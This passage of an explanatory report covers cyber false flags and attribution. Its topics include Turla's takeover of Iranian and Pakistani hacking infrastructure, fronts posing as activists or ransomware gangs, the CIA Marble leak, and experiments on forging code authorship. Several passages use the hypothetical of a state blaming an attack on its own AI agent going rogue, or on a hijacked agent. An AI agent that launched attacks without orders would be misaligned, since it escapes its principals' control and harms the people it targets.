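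Symantec attributed the password stealer to Turla even though it came from APT34's server. The program was a version of the public tool Mimikatz with almost all of the original code removed. Turla often rewrites public tools this heavily, but APT34 is not known to. Symantec had seen the same sample in only one other attack, against an educational target in Britain in 2017, where a known Turla tool had installed it. The sample also had an unusual packer (a wrapper that disguises a program's code) that Symantec had found only on Turla's malware.

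Symantec considered the packer exclusive to Turla partly because it had also found it on an installer for Neuron, which it believed to be Turla's own tool. Four months later the agencies judged that Neuron was Iranian, which weakened that argument. The packer may still be Turla's, since Turla installed Neuron on its own victims and could have packed it first, but its appearance on an Iranian tool no longer shows that. Symantec's overall conclusion holds regardless of who wrote the packer, because the agencies saw Turla's servers connecting to the Poison Frog panels.

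### Stealing from other spies

Turla also installed its own implants on the systems that one Iranian group used to run its operations, and copied data from them. The data included keystroke logs of the Iranian hackers at work. Turla obtained lists of their active victims, passwords for their servers, and the code to build tools such as Neuron that would work without any Iranian server.

This theft is the strongest evidence that the takeover was hostile, since Turla would not have had to infect a partner's computers to get its tools. It is not obvious why Turla needed to scan thousands of addresses if it had lists of victims. Turla may have scanned before the theft, which the agencies do not date, or the lists may have covered only part of what the Iranians had infected.

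Researchers call this fourth-party collection, meaning that one spy service collects intelligence through another's operation. It has benefits unrelated to shifting blame. The first group has already broken in, chosen the interesting files and copied them to a server, where the second group can take them without exposing its own tools on the victim's network. The second group can also search the stolen files for passwords and go back for whatever the first group missed.

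In a December 2024 report on a later Turla operation, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network company Lumen, argues that hackers are unusually easy targets for other hackers. According to the report, they cannot safely run modern security software, because hackers who installed it have had their secret tools exposed. They also routinely delete the logs that might reveal an intruder.

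### Was it a false flag?

RFE/RL reported that the Russians had attacked their targets "while pretending to be Iranian", and quoted the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, on hackers who "seek to mask their identity". In the advisory itself, the agencies say Turla used Iranian tools and access to meet its "own intelligence requirements", but they do not accuse it of trying to frame Iran.

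Symantec considered four explanations for the intrusion it had studied. One was that the password stealer had always belonged to APT34, which would mean there was no hijacking. Symantec thought this unlikely because of the earlier attack in Britain, and because Turla's appearance on the network at the same time would have to be a coincidence. The other three explanations all involve a hijacking, but with different motives.

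- **Deception.** Turla may have wanted investigators to blame Iran. It had already misled investigators in 2012 with a planted Chinese program. But in the Middle Eastern case Turla also controlled other computers on the same network from its own servers, with tools that investigators could trace to it. That would have been a strange way to make the intrusion look Iranian.
- **A way in.** Turla may have wanted this particular target, discovered that APT34 was already inside, and used APT34's access. The timing broadly fits, since Turla's first known activity and its use of the APT34 server were a day apart. Symantec did not see how Turla first got in, however, and the first Turla tool appeared the day before the download from APT34's server. If that server was the entrance, Turla must have used it earlier without Symantec detecting it.
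- **Opportunism.** Turla may have come across APT34 while preparing its own attack and used the server to cause some confusion. Leaked APT34 documents had revealed that the Poison Frog panel was vulnerable, so this could have been a cheap trick.

Symantec did not choose between these motives, and Turla could have had more than one. The main one was most plausibly access, because Turla searched thousands of IP addresses for existing backdoors and copied the Iranians' files, neither of which would have helped it frame Iran.

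Some evidence suggests that Turla meant to implicate Iran. Turla installed Iranian implants on new victims although it had plenty of its own. This both hid its own tools and made Iran look responsible, and nothing in the public record shows which benefit mattered more. Turla's implants also installed IntelliAdmin, a legitimate administration program that APT34 was known to use, on computers that APT34 had never infected. But unlike the forged Rich header in Olympic Destroyer, IntelliAdmin had a practical use, because Turla could run commands on other machines with it.

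On the public evidence, the Iranian case is infrastructure hijacking but not a proven false flag. Nobody has shown that Turla arranged the operation so that Iran would be blamed, although Turla must have realised that this could happen. Researchers who followed its later operations emphasise different things. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) concludes that Turla uses other groups' tools and servers "exclusively for facilitating espionage operations". Black Lotus Labs stresses that the practice also shifts blame onto the other group if investigators discover the intrusion. These positions are compatible because Microsoft's is about Turla's purpose and Black Lotus Labs' is mostly about the effect.

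### Why hijacked servers mislead more than forged clues

The forged header in Olympic Destroyer contradicted the rest of the file, but hijacking another group's tools and servers need not create any contradiction. An investigator in the Middle East could have found an implant that APT34 itself had installed after a break-in, receiving orders from APT34's own server. The malware, the server and the choice of victim would all have pointed to Iran, and examining each more closely would only have confirmed it. The investigator's mistake would have been to assume that APT34 sent the orders because it owned the server.

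To avoid that mistake, investigators need to know who is connecting to the server from the attacker's side. The victim usually cannot see this, but intelligence agencies and companies that carry large amounts of internet traffic sometimes can. Otherwise, investigators have to wait for the hijacker to use one of its own tools, as Turla did with its password stealer. A hijacker that only read files on the other group's server might leave no trace on the victim's network.

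Blaming Iran would also have been partly right, because APT34 did break into the network in November 2017. The accusation would have been wrong only if it included what Turla did from January 2018.

Hijacking is a more limited disguise than imitating any group whose malware is available, because attackers can hide only behind groups they have managed to hack. Microsoft adds that the hijacked group's victims may not be the ones the attackers want, and that a careless group can set off security alerts that expose the attackers too.

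The same problem could complicate a claim that an AI went rogue. If Belmark traced a break-in to one of Arland's AI agents, it could not tell from the server's address alone whether a third state had taken over the agent.

### Old criminal infections and Pakistani spies

Turla's next known takeover was much simpler. Andromeda was a criminal network of infected computers, active from at least 2011 until an operation disrupted it in 2017. Some infected USB drives stayed in circulation. Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections* reports that in December 2021 an employee of a Ukrainian organisation opened a malicious link on one of these drives, infecting the computer with a version of Andromeda dating back to at least 2013.

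Andromeda's implants were still trying to contact expired domain names. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Mandiant found that someone had re-registered at least three of these domains and was using them to gather information about the infected computers. The new owner then sent espionage tools to selected victims in Ukraine. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes several of the tools and tactics as consistent with Turla's earlier operations, which is a more cautious attribution than in the Iranian case.

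The criminals behind Andromeda had long since stopped using its domain names, and Turla did not have to break into anybody's server. Mandiant suggested, in a comment published by Security Solutions Media (2023), that Turla could pick the victims it wanted because somebody else had already done the conspicuous work of spreading the malware. By contrast, an earlier FSB worm, Agent.BTZ, had spread far beyond what its makers intended and exposed their operations.

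The largest recorded takeover involved a Pakistani group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156, which spies mainly on Afghanistan and India. Black Lotus Labs found that Turla entered one of the group's command-and-control servers in December 2022 and eventually infiltrated 33 of them.

The discovery depended on seeing traffic on both sides of the Pakistani servers. Black Lotus Labs was already watching the Pakistani group when it noticed 11 of the group's servers communicating with three unfamiliar ones, rented from a company the group had not used before. Microsoft confirmed that the three belonged to Turla. An investigator with access only to a victim's computer would have seen the Pakistani server and might well have looked no further.

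Turla then moved from the servers to the Pakistani hackers' own workstations. On 4 May 2023, a computer in Pakistan spent more than four hours logged in to one of the hackers' servers. For about two hours that morning, it was also in contact with a Turla server that was controlling infected machines in the Afghan government. Black Lotus Labs concluded that Turla had infected a hacker's computer. As in the Iranian case, this is good evidence of a hostile takeover, because allies would not normally need to plant malware on each other's machines.

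Turla used this access differently in Afghanistan and India. In Afghanistan it used the Pakistani implants to install its own on computers in the foreign ministry, the intelligence directorate and consulates abroad. In India it mostly kept to the Pakistani servers, some of which held files stolen from military and defence institutions. Microsoft saw it install an implant through Pakistani malware on only one Indian desktop, and Black Lotus Labs saw no such installations. Russia's political relationship with India or a division of responsibilities within the FSB might explain the difference, but Microsoft admits it may have missed other cases.

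Microsoft also found that Turla loaded malware through the same legitimate Windows program that the Pakistani hackers often used, and gave its malicious file a similar name. Turla may have been trying to pass as the Pakistani group, or it may equally have found it convenient to copy a method that already worked on those machines.

### Stolen, bought or shared

Turla's malware sometimes arrives through another group's tools without any sign that Turla stole from that group. Microsoft described two such cases in Ukraine in a second post, a week after its first. In March and April 2024, Turla reached devices associated with the Ukrainian military through Amadey, malware that criminals mostly use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Turla surveyed the infected devices and selected some for further spying, including some connected through Starlink, the satellite service common on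 the front line.

Amadey's makers rent it out, so Turla may have been an ordinary customer. Turla had added the address of its own server to the Amadey installer, which Microsoft thought could mean that Turla did not control Amadey's command-and-control system. That would suggest Turla had not taken Amadey over, but Microsoft left the question open. Microsoft was also unsure how Turla gained the use of an implant in January 2024 that belonged to Storm-1837, a Russia-based group that targets Ukrainian drone pilots. It inferred the connection because Turla's installer appeared on the device when Storm-1837's implant ran.

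Turla's clearest case of cooperation is with Gamaredon, a group that has infected hundreds or thousands of machines, mostly in Ukraine. The Slovak security firm ESET published the evidence in *Gamaredon x Turla collab* (2025). On one Ukrainian machine in February 2025, a Gamaredon tool downloaded a command that restarted Kazuar, a Turla implant that had probably stopped working. In April and June, other Gamaredon tools installed Kazuar on three machines.

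ESET considered it very likely that Gamaredon had given Turla access, but it also examined two other explanations. Turla might have hijacked Gamaredon's infrastructure, as it had done with other groups. This was technically possible because one Gamaredon tool contained a password for editing the web page from which the tool received commands, but Turla would have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole sequence of tools. Alternatively, Gamaredon might have had its own copy of Kazuar. ESET had found Turla on only seven Ukrainian machines in 18 months, and doubted that a group as noisy as Gamaredon would have used Kazuar so sparingly.

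Much of the case that Turla and Gamaredon cooperated comes from outside the malware. An infected computer can look almost the same whether one group shared its access or the other stole it. Both groups belong to the FSB, Turla to its Center 16 and Gamaredon to its Center 18, and Ukraine's security service had reported an apparent joint campaign by the two centers in 2018. ESET's conclusion that the groups cooperated is reasonable, but it would be harder to defend if they worked for different countries.

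| Period | Whose access Turla used | How Turla got it | Takeover or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Iranian groups, including APT34 | Entered their servers and infected their operational systems | Takeover |
| 2022 | Andromeda, a criminal network | Registered lapsed domain names | Takeover of something abandoned |
| 2022 | Tomiris, a Kazakhstan-based group | Used its implant in an attempted attack | Unclear |
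| 2022–2024 | Storm-0156, Pakistan | Entered its servers and workstations; first step unknown | Takeover |
| January 2024 | Storm-1837, Russia | Unknown | Unclear |
| March–April 2024 | Amadey, criminal malware | Rented or stole it | Unclear |
| 2025 | Gamaredon, also FSB | Very likely received it from Gamaredon | Cooperation |

By December 2024, Microsoft had counted at least six other groups whose tools or servers Turla had used over seven years. Microsoft therefore considers this a deliberate method, but one that is unusual among hackers in general, so the Turla cases are a poor guide to how often attacks are attributed to the wrong group.

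### Turla in 2026

European governments have become much more definite about who runs Turla since 2019, when the NCSC described the group only as "suspected to be Russia-based". On 13 July 2026 France and the European Union formally attributed Turla's espionage to Russia (Clubic, *La France accuse officiellement la Russie de cyberespionnage avec Turla*, 2026). The EU and Britain also imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions (Stan, *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem*, 2026). The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations (PCWPlus, *Orosz kiberkémeket és technológiai cégeket szankcionált az EU*) and stated that the FSB's Center 16 directs Turla.

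Turla is still active. *STOCKSTAY Another Day*, an analysis for Google (Jones, 2026), describes an implant that Turla has used against Ukrainian government and military organisations since at least December 2022. The hackers delivered it partly through Ukrainian systems they had already broken into, including government services. This time Turla hid behind systems in its victims' own country rather than those of a rival group.

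In November 2026 ESET described an operation that relied even less on outside servers. Turla had installed a set of tools called Cereal on government email servers in Kazakhstan and Romania, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian hackers compromised government email servers to steal NATO, EU correspondence*. In Romania it collected messages exchanged with NATO and EU institutions. The tools hid inside the email server's normal processes and avoided "external infrastructure that could be discovered and blocked". Investigators therefore lack the kind of evidence that exposed the Iranian and Pakistani takeovers, where they could see Turla's own servers connecting to someone else's.

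## Other exposed disguises, and the ones nobody has found

Turla had to break into other hackers' servers before it could operate through them. Most other disguises on record took far less work, often just a few foreign words in the malware or a ransom demand that nobody meant to collect. Investigators usually saw through these quickly, but identifying the state responsible and naming it publicly often took much longer.

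### Posing as another country's hackers

Apart from Olympic Destroyer, public examples of one state's hackers framing another's are rare, and the intent is often uncertain. In 2017 the British company BAE Systems studied malware that Lazarus had used against Polish banks. One component took its commands in Russian words spelled with Latin letters. CyberScoop gives one as "podgotovkaskotiny", roughly "preparation of the cattle". According to SC Magazine's *Malware targeting banks contains apparent false flags designed to frame Russians*, the words had wrong verb tenses and other mistakes that suggested online translation, and BAE concluded that they were a decoy.

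The Cipher Brief reports that native Russian speakers quickly noticed the mistakes. It is less clear whom Lazarus hoped to frame. The Cipher Brief mentions both the Russian government and Russian-speaking criminals, and the criminals would have been the more natural suspects in a bank robbery.

Odd foreign words in malware do not always mean deception, even from a group with this history. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* describes Lazarus malware from late 2017 whose functions had Chinese names. The words for "decode" and "key" made sense in context, but a third, "yinzi" (factor or money), did not. Lazarus may have been trying to frame the Chinese, or it may have bought the code from a Chinese supplier or employed a programmer whose Chinese was imperfect.

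The best-documented case after the Olympics involves a Chinese espionage group that left Iranian clues. Mandiant's *UNC215* (2021) describes break-ins at Israeli government institutions, IT providers and telecoms companies from January 2019. Some of the group's malware stored its settings under Farsi names that native speakers rarely use, so they seemed to come from automatic translation. On at least three occasions the group also used a web shell that Iranian hackers had developed and whose code had leaked on Telegram a few weeks earlier. A document sent to a suspected Turkish government target contained file paths beginning "C:\Users\Iran".

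Mandiant says only that these clues "may have been intended to mislead analysts". The leaked web shell is the weakest evidence of deception, since the attackers may have used it simply because it was free and it worked. The Farsi names and the "Iran" folder are harder to explain that way, because the programs would have run equally well with any other words.

The rest of the operation did not fit the disguise. The group used its signature malware, reused identical files against several victims, and ran servers that shared the same security certificates. One sample of that malware had a suspected target in Iran. Mandiant called the group Chinese but did not name an agency behind it, and had only low confidence in a link to APT27, a known Chinese group. Mandiant's report came more than two and a half years after the first break-ins in Israel, but it does not mention anyone blaming Iran in the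 meantime.

Israel and Iran regularly accuse each other of cyberattacks, so Iran was a believable culprit, which can make even a crude disguise dangerous. Priscilla Moriuchi of Recorded Future told Fortune (2020) in January, when tensions between the United States and Iran were high, that false flags created "a lot of potential for mistaken escalation". Mandiant's John Hultquist was wary of reading too much into his company's success. "There may come a day when these things fool us," he said in CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers posed as Iranians to breach Israeli targets, FireEye says*.

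### Invented activists

States more often invent a culprit than frame another state. On 8 April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and put jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts. A group calling itself the CyberCaliphate claimed the attack for Islamic State. The hackers used malware designed to destroy the network's systems, and its director-general says in the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* that they nearly succeeded.

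French authorities at first believed the attack on TV5 Monde was terrorism, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. Two months later, DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) reported that investigators were looking at APT28, the Russian group also called Sofacy. Evidence listed by the security website Packet Storm included code typed on a Cyrillic keyboard and built during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, and jihadist messages full of grammatical mistakes. All of that would be easy to fake. The better clue came from the security firm FireEye, which found the CyberCaliphate's website in the same block of internet addresses as other APT28 servers.

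France waited ten years to make the accusation official. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) states that the GRU used APT28 to sabotage the station. Nobody has publicly explained why Russia would have wanted to pose as Islamic State in France.

Guccifer 2.0, a persona with no real movement behind it, claimed in June 2016 to be a lone hacker who had broken into the US Democratic National Committee, and began publishing the party's documents. Within days, researchers noticed Russian traces in some of the files. Huntress' *What is a false flag in cybersecurity?* mentions Cyrillic characters and Russian-language settings in the documents' metadata, the information a program saves about a file and its author. Prosecutors later offered stronger evidence, alleging that GRU officers had used a server in Moscow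 to look up English phrases hours before the same phrases appeared in the persona's first post.

Iran has used the same kind of cover repeatedly. Starting in September 2012, hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic under the name of Hamas's armed wing, the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Brigades, and wrote their code comments in Arabic. Hank Thomas of Strategic Cyber Ventures told The Cipher Brief that his firm's linguists found some Farsi mixed in, which helped them trace the attacks to Tehran.

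In 2023 a group called the CyberAv3ngers broke into water systems across the United States and left messages declaring Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. The US Treasury soon imposed sanctions on six officials of the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for directing the attacks. *Beyond Hacktivism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this kind of disguise a recurring pattern in Iranian operations.

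### Ransom demands as cover

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. The scheme only works if paying can bring the files back, so investigators can spot an impostor by checking whether the malware makes recovery possible.

Sandworm's NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, was disguised as ransomware. A ransomware victim normally sends the gang an identification code, which the gang uses to work out the right decryption key. NotPetya displayed random characters instead of a code, so its makers could not have restored anyone's files. Researchers noticed this within days. Ransomware had been a reasonable first guess because the WannaCry worm had spread a month earlier using the same leaked American exploit, EternalBlue. The United States and Britain formally blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. They have also blamed North Korea for WannaCry.

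The hackers behind WhisperGate also disguised their malware as ransomware when they attacked Ukraine in January 2022, shortly before Russia's invasion. The malware replaced the part of the disk that starts the computer with a ransom note, then destroyed the victim's files. It first appeared on 13 January, and by 16 January the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued an alert, *Microsoft Warns of Destructive Malware Targeting Ukrainian Organizations* (2022), which called the note "a ruse".

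Identifying the hackers was harder. Microsoft initially found no notable link between WhisperGate and any group it knew. Hackers had also defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites that week with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and faulty Polish. A Ukrainian security official blamed the defacements on a group tied to Belarusian intelligence, while other Ukrainian officials suspected Russia. In June 2023, Microsoft connected both the defacements and WhisperGate to a group it called Cadet Blizzard, which it said the GRU sponsored (Microsoft, 2023).

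In early 2026 hackers contacted a company's employees over Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens and type their passwords into text files, and copied the company's data. They then demanded a ransom in the name of Chaos, a real criminal group that rents its ransomware to other hackers. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) attributes the intrusion with moderate confidence to MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry.

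Rapid7 was suspicious partly because the hackers never encrypted any files and told employees to look for a note with login details that neither Rapid7 nor the victim could find. The hackers had also signed their malware with a certificate, in the name "Donald Gay", that researchers had already tied to MuddyWater, and used a server domain from an earlier MuddyWater campaign. A certificate can mislead, as the Stuxnet certificate did when TigerMilk reused it, but here the servers and methods also pointed to MuddyWater.

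Rapid7 calls this a false flag, but the label is debatable because the stolen data did appear on Chaos's own leak site. MuddyWater may therefore have been a paying customer of the gang it was hiding behind. The hackers may also have wanted the money. The Record's *Iranian government hackers using Chaos ransomware as cover, researchers say* notes that some Iranian government hackers have used their official access to commit crimes for personal profit. Rapid7 considers profit an unlikely main motive because the hackers skipped encryption and installed remote-access tools to stay on the network.

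Even a disguise that lasts a few weeks can be useful. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders who see ransomware may at first treat the case as ordinary crime, which slows attribution. While they negotiate over stolen files, they may also overlook the tools the spies left behind.

### How long the disguises held

| Case | Apparent culprit | How long it held | What exposed it |
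|---|---|---|---|
| TV5Monde, 2015 | CyberCaliphate, an invented group claiming a real movement | Two months; ten years until France formally blamed Russia | Servers near APT28's; Russian keyboard and office hours |
| Guccifer 2.0, 2016 | An invented lone hacker | Days; four months until US intelligence blamed Russia | Russian settings in the documents |
| Lazarus bank malware, 2017 | Real Russian-speaking hackers | Until Russian speakers read the code | Bad Russian |
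| NotPetya, 2017 | An invented ransomware gang | Days; almost eight months until the US and Britain blamed Russia | No way to restore files |
| UNC215, 2019–2021 | Real Iranian spies | Unclear whether it fooled anyone | The group's usual malware, servers and certificates |
| WhisperGate, 2022 | An invented ransomware gang | Three days; 17 months until Microsoft named a GRU-sponsored group | No way to restore files |
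| CyberAv3ngers, 2023 | Invented activists | Weeks | US government findings, mostly unpublished |
| Chaos, 2026 | A real ransomware gang | Months at most | Known certificate and server; no encryption |

False fronts, such as the invented activists and ransomware gangs, are a closer precedent for a rogue-AI claim than the forged Korean or Iranian clues. A state using a front doesn't have to accuse another country. It only has to claim that someone else decided to attack, as Arland does when it blames its AI agent. But Russia and Iran used their fronts to deny any connection to the attack, whereas Arland admits that the agent was its own. A government employee who hacks for private profit is a closer precedent still, because the state's own resources are involved and the dispute is about whether anyone gave an order.

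### The CIA's Marble code

The United States has also faced accusations of planting evidence, mostly based on leaked CIA files. On 31 March 2017 WikiLeaks published the source code of a CIA programming tool called Marble. Malware often contains readable text, such as file names and error messages, that analysts can match with earlier samples. Marble scrambles this text. According to SecurityWeek, it can choose a scrambling method at random, so that investigators cannot link two programs to the same developer.

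The code came with test examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* suggests that the CIA could use these languages for a "double game". A programmer would write Chinese text into the malware and then visibly try to hide it. Investigators who found the text would trust it more because someone had tried to hide it.

Security researchers who read the code were unconvinced. Jake Williams, founder of Rendition Infosec, says in Softpedia's *The code obfuscating tool is used to confuse researchers* (2017) that the foreign examples show only that the CIA tested the tool on other alphabets. The foreign text was largely gibberish, as CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what's in its latest CIA leak* points out, and would not have fooled a careful reader. Another researcher, Jonathan Nichols, told CyberScoop that Marble's scrambling follows a pattern that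 analysts can detect and reverse, and that he would hire programmers who spoke the language if he were planning a false flag.

Marble's test examples are not evidence that the CIA ever planted foreign words in its programs. Marble could have processed a program with Chinese text in it, but planting foreign words takes no special tool, as Lazarus had shown with its mangled Russian.

WikiLeaks had made a similar claim three weeks earlier about UMBRAGE, a CIA group that collected other hackers' techniques. WikiLeaks said the CIA could use them to leave other countries' "fingerprints" on its attacks. The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) found that the group was building a library of short, reusable pieces of code, often modelled on public tools, to save its programmers work. In other documents, the CIA told its hackers to remove timestamps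 and scramble text, which would hide the agency without implicating anyone else. The Intercept found nothing about tricking investigators into blaming Russia.

This doesn't prove that the CIA has never run a false flag, since plans for one probably wouldn't be kept in a collection of programming tools. But people who cite Marble as proof that it has are claiming more than the files support. Some did so immediately, arguing on social media that the CIA had posed as Russia to hack the Democratic National Committee.

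Seven years later, China made the most elaborate use of Marble as evidence against the United States. The United States says that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, broke into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere to prepare for future attacks. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center rejected this in three reports during 2024. The third, *Volt Typhoon III*, reproduces parts of Marble's source code and says that the tool can insert text in five languages, "obviously" to frame the countries that use them. It then cites secret documents from the United States and its allies that describe deception as part of influence operations, and infers from them that Volt Typhoon is an American false flag.

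CVERC does not link Marble to the intrusions. Its chapter on the tool presents no Volt Typhoon malware that Marble had processed, and no planted Chinese word that misled the Americans. Marble would also have been an odd choice, because Volt Typhoon is known for using the administration tools already on its victims' computers, which leaves little malware in which to plant text. CVERC also cites more than 50 foreign experts who doubted the American case, but The Hacker News (2024) points out that it names none of them.

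The Chinese account also gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. CVERC's first report argued that Volt Typhoon was merely a ransomware group, citing what Risky Biz News' *China says the US is framing other countries for espionage operations* describes as some similarities in code. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), the spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated that claim and then accused the United States of inserting Chinese text to frame others. But if criminals carried out the intrusions, the Americans didn't need to disguise them with Marble. CVERC tries to reconcile the two explanations by saying that American agencies can imitate criminal gangs, but it again infers what the agencies did from what they could do.

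A real capability can serve as an alibi even without evidence that anyone used it. The same will be true of AI agents' ability to act without orders.

### Disguises that nobody has found

We can't tell from these cases how often cyber disguises work, because we know only about the ones someone has seen through. The Cipher Brief writes that false flags that succeed "will not appear to observers as a false flag at all". They would be recorded as ordinary attacks by Iran, North Korea or some criminal gang.

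Nobody can calculate how often false flags succeed from the published cases, because those include only the disguises that investigators exposed. If investigators have exposed ten, states may have attempted only those ten, or they may have attempted a hundred, of which ninety may have worked. Maurer thinks it will probably take years to learn which operations were false flags, except for those that drew the full attention of a major state's spies.

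The exposed cases may also be unusually clumsy. Bad Russian is easy to catch, and a state that hired fluent speakers would not appear in the table. Hackers can learn from each exposure, too, and Securelist warns that they follow researchers' reports closely. Rapid7 suspects that MuddyWater adopted the Chaos name after investigators tied its earlier work with Qilin, another ransomware group, to Iran's intelligence ministry.

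James Lewis of CSIS told The Cipher Brief that there are "surprisingly few" known false flags and that many of them trace back to Russia. He thinks a successful one takes more skill than people assume. That is plausible, given how many details the Olympic hackers got wrong. But the count would also be low if successful false flags had gone undetected, and Russia's share may partly reflect how closely Western investigators watch it.

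A better reason to think that few cases remain undiscovered is that intelligence services can gather evidence hackers cannot easily forge. Robert Dannenberg, a former head of the CIA's Central Eurasia division, told The Cipher Brief that false flags "generally don't fool intelligence services for very long", although they confuse the public. Some services watch the attackers at work. In 2010, four years before the Sony attack, the NSA reportedly broke into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet. Dutch intelligence reportedly entered the network of a Moscow university building where hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service worked, and used the corridor's security cameras to identify people coming and going.

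Dannenberg's view still depends partly on the same record. An intelligence service that a rival had fooled would not know it, and so would not count the case as a failure. Few states have this kind of access, and those that do cannot be inside every hacking group at once. Although nobody had set out to deceive it, Britain's cyber agency took almost two years to correct its public account of the Iranian tools it had attributed to Turla.

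The two positions fit different kinds of attack. After sabotage on the scale of the Olympics attack or NotPetya, several capable governments investigate, and a disguise has to hold up against evidence from inside the attackers' own networks. It seems unlikely to last long, at least if the attackers belong to a state that those governments watch closely. Quiet espionage against a ministry in a smaller country may get only one investigation, by a company that will often have no reason to doubt the first plausible answer.

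## Experiments on forging and detecting a programmer's traces

Experiments, unlike real cases, can measure how often disguises work, because the researchers know who wrote each program. They can disguise some of the programs, ask a person or a machine to identify who wrote them, and count the mistakes. Most of these experiments deal with programming style, such as how someone names variables or arranges loops, but a few deal with whole attacks.

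A programmer may disguise code simply to avoid recognition, or to make it pass as a particular other person's. Only the second would be a false flag, and it was harder than avoiding recognition in every experiment that measured both.

### A hacking contest with known culprits

The DEFCON hacking conference holds a yearly contest in which each team defends a server and attacks everyone else's. All the servers run the same deliberately flawed programs. A team under attack can study the incoming traffic, copy the attack and use it on another team, sometimes within minutes. The organisers record who attacked whom.

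Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, used recordings of about 10 million attacks by 20 teams in a 2013 capture-the-flag contest. They trained several classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to identify which team had launched each attack. The classifiers were trained on the first 90 percent of the attacks on each team and tested on the rest. The best one identified the attacker correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for random guessing among 19 possible attackers. Most of its mistakes involved attacks that several teams had used against the same target.

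The researchers call this copying "deception", but the teams had an obvious reason to copy an attack that worked, and the data contain no evidence that any team wanted to frame a rival. The contest is therefore better evidence about innocent code reuse than about false flags.

Copied attacks also helped with attribution. Accuracy fell to 34 percent when the researchers removed them from the training data. In *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues then wrote rules to narrow the list of suspects, based partly on how quickly each team tended to copy attacks. A classifier that chose only from the shorter list was right 62 percent of the time. But the rules excluded the real attacker in 22 percent of cases, which the classifier therefore could not get right.

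### People imitating other people

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018), Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno asked 28 programmers to rewrite one person's program so that it looked like another's. The programs came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many people solve the same problems. The volunteers had no training in forgery and did not know how the classifier worked. Even so, 61 percent of their first attempts passed as the target's work. After they could test their forgeries on the classifier and revise them, 70 percent passed, and 80 percent at least hid the original author. The study produced only 27 usable forgeries.

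Another 21 people acted as analysts. Each studied one author's style and then judged 12 programs, four of which were forgeries of that author. They accepted 57 percent of the forgeries as genuine but judged 93 percent of the other programs correctly. The researchers then told them that some programs might be forgeries and asked them to judge the same 12 again. This time they accepted 24 percent of the forgeries, but their accuracy on the other programs fell to 76 percent.

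Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the programs a second time. The loss of accuracy on genuine code would also matter more in practice, where forgeries are probably much rarer than one in three. If one program in a hundred were forged, and all the mistakes about genuine code were false suspicions, analysts with these error rates would raise about thirty false alarms for every forgery they caught. A general warning gives analysts a reason to be suspicious but no way to check their suspicions, whereas Kaspersky could test the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer by comparing it with the program it was supposed to describe.

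### Automatic forgery

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) presents software that rewrites a program in another style without changing what the program does. The researchers tested it on code by 204 Code Jam contestants, using two classifiers that normally identified the right author about nine times in ten. After the rewriting, the classifiers misidentified the author in 99 percent of cases.

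To test impersonation, the researchers picked 20 of the programmers and tried to pass off each one's code as that of each of the others, for a total of 380 pairs. With two samples of the target's code, the software succeeded 77 percent of the time against one classifier and 81 percent against the other. Without samples, it succeeded about 70 percent of the time. Most impersonations changed no more than ten lines. When 15 students and professionals tried to tell rewritten programs from originals, they were right 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

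These success rates depend on the software being able to submit one version after another to the classifier and see how the scores changed. Real attackers would not have this advantage. A state that wants to frame Lazarus, for example, cannot ask Western intelligence agencies whom they would blame for each draft of its malware. When the software had to test its versions on a substitute classifier instead, impersonation succeeded 52 percent of the time, although part of that drop came from having less code to learn from.

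### Language models as judges of authorship

The older classifiers needed training on several programs by each suspect. Language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, can compare programs without such training. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one code sample from each of 500 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, then tested whether each model could identify which of the 500 had written a new program. Each was right about 65 percent of the time, at about $1.60 per program.

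Choi and colleagues also tested the models on disguised code, some of it rewritten using the method of Quiring and colleagues. In the avoidance test, one person had written both programs, but one was disguised as somebody else's. The models failed to recognise the shared author in 44 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model, the disguise and the wording of the question. In the imitation test, the models compared a person's real code with a stranger's imitation of it. They mistook the imitation for that person's own work in only 3 to 26 percent of cases.

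| Study | Who judged the code | Avoided recognition | Passed as a chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simko and colleagues | A classifier | 80% | 70% |
| Quiring and colleagues | Two classifiers | 99% | 69–81% |
| Choi and colleagues | Two language models | 44–88% | 3–26% |

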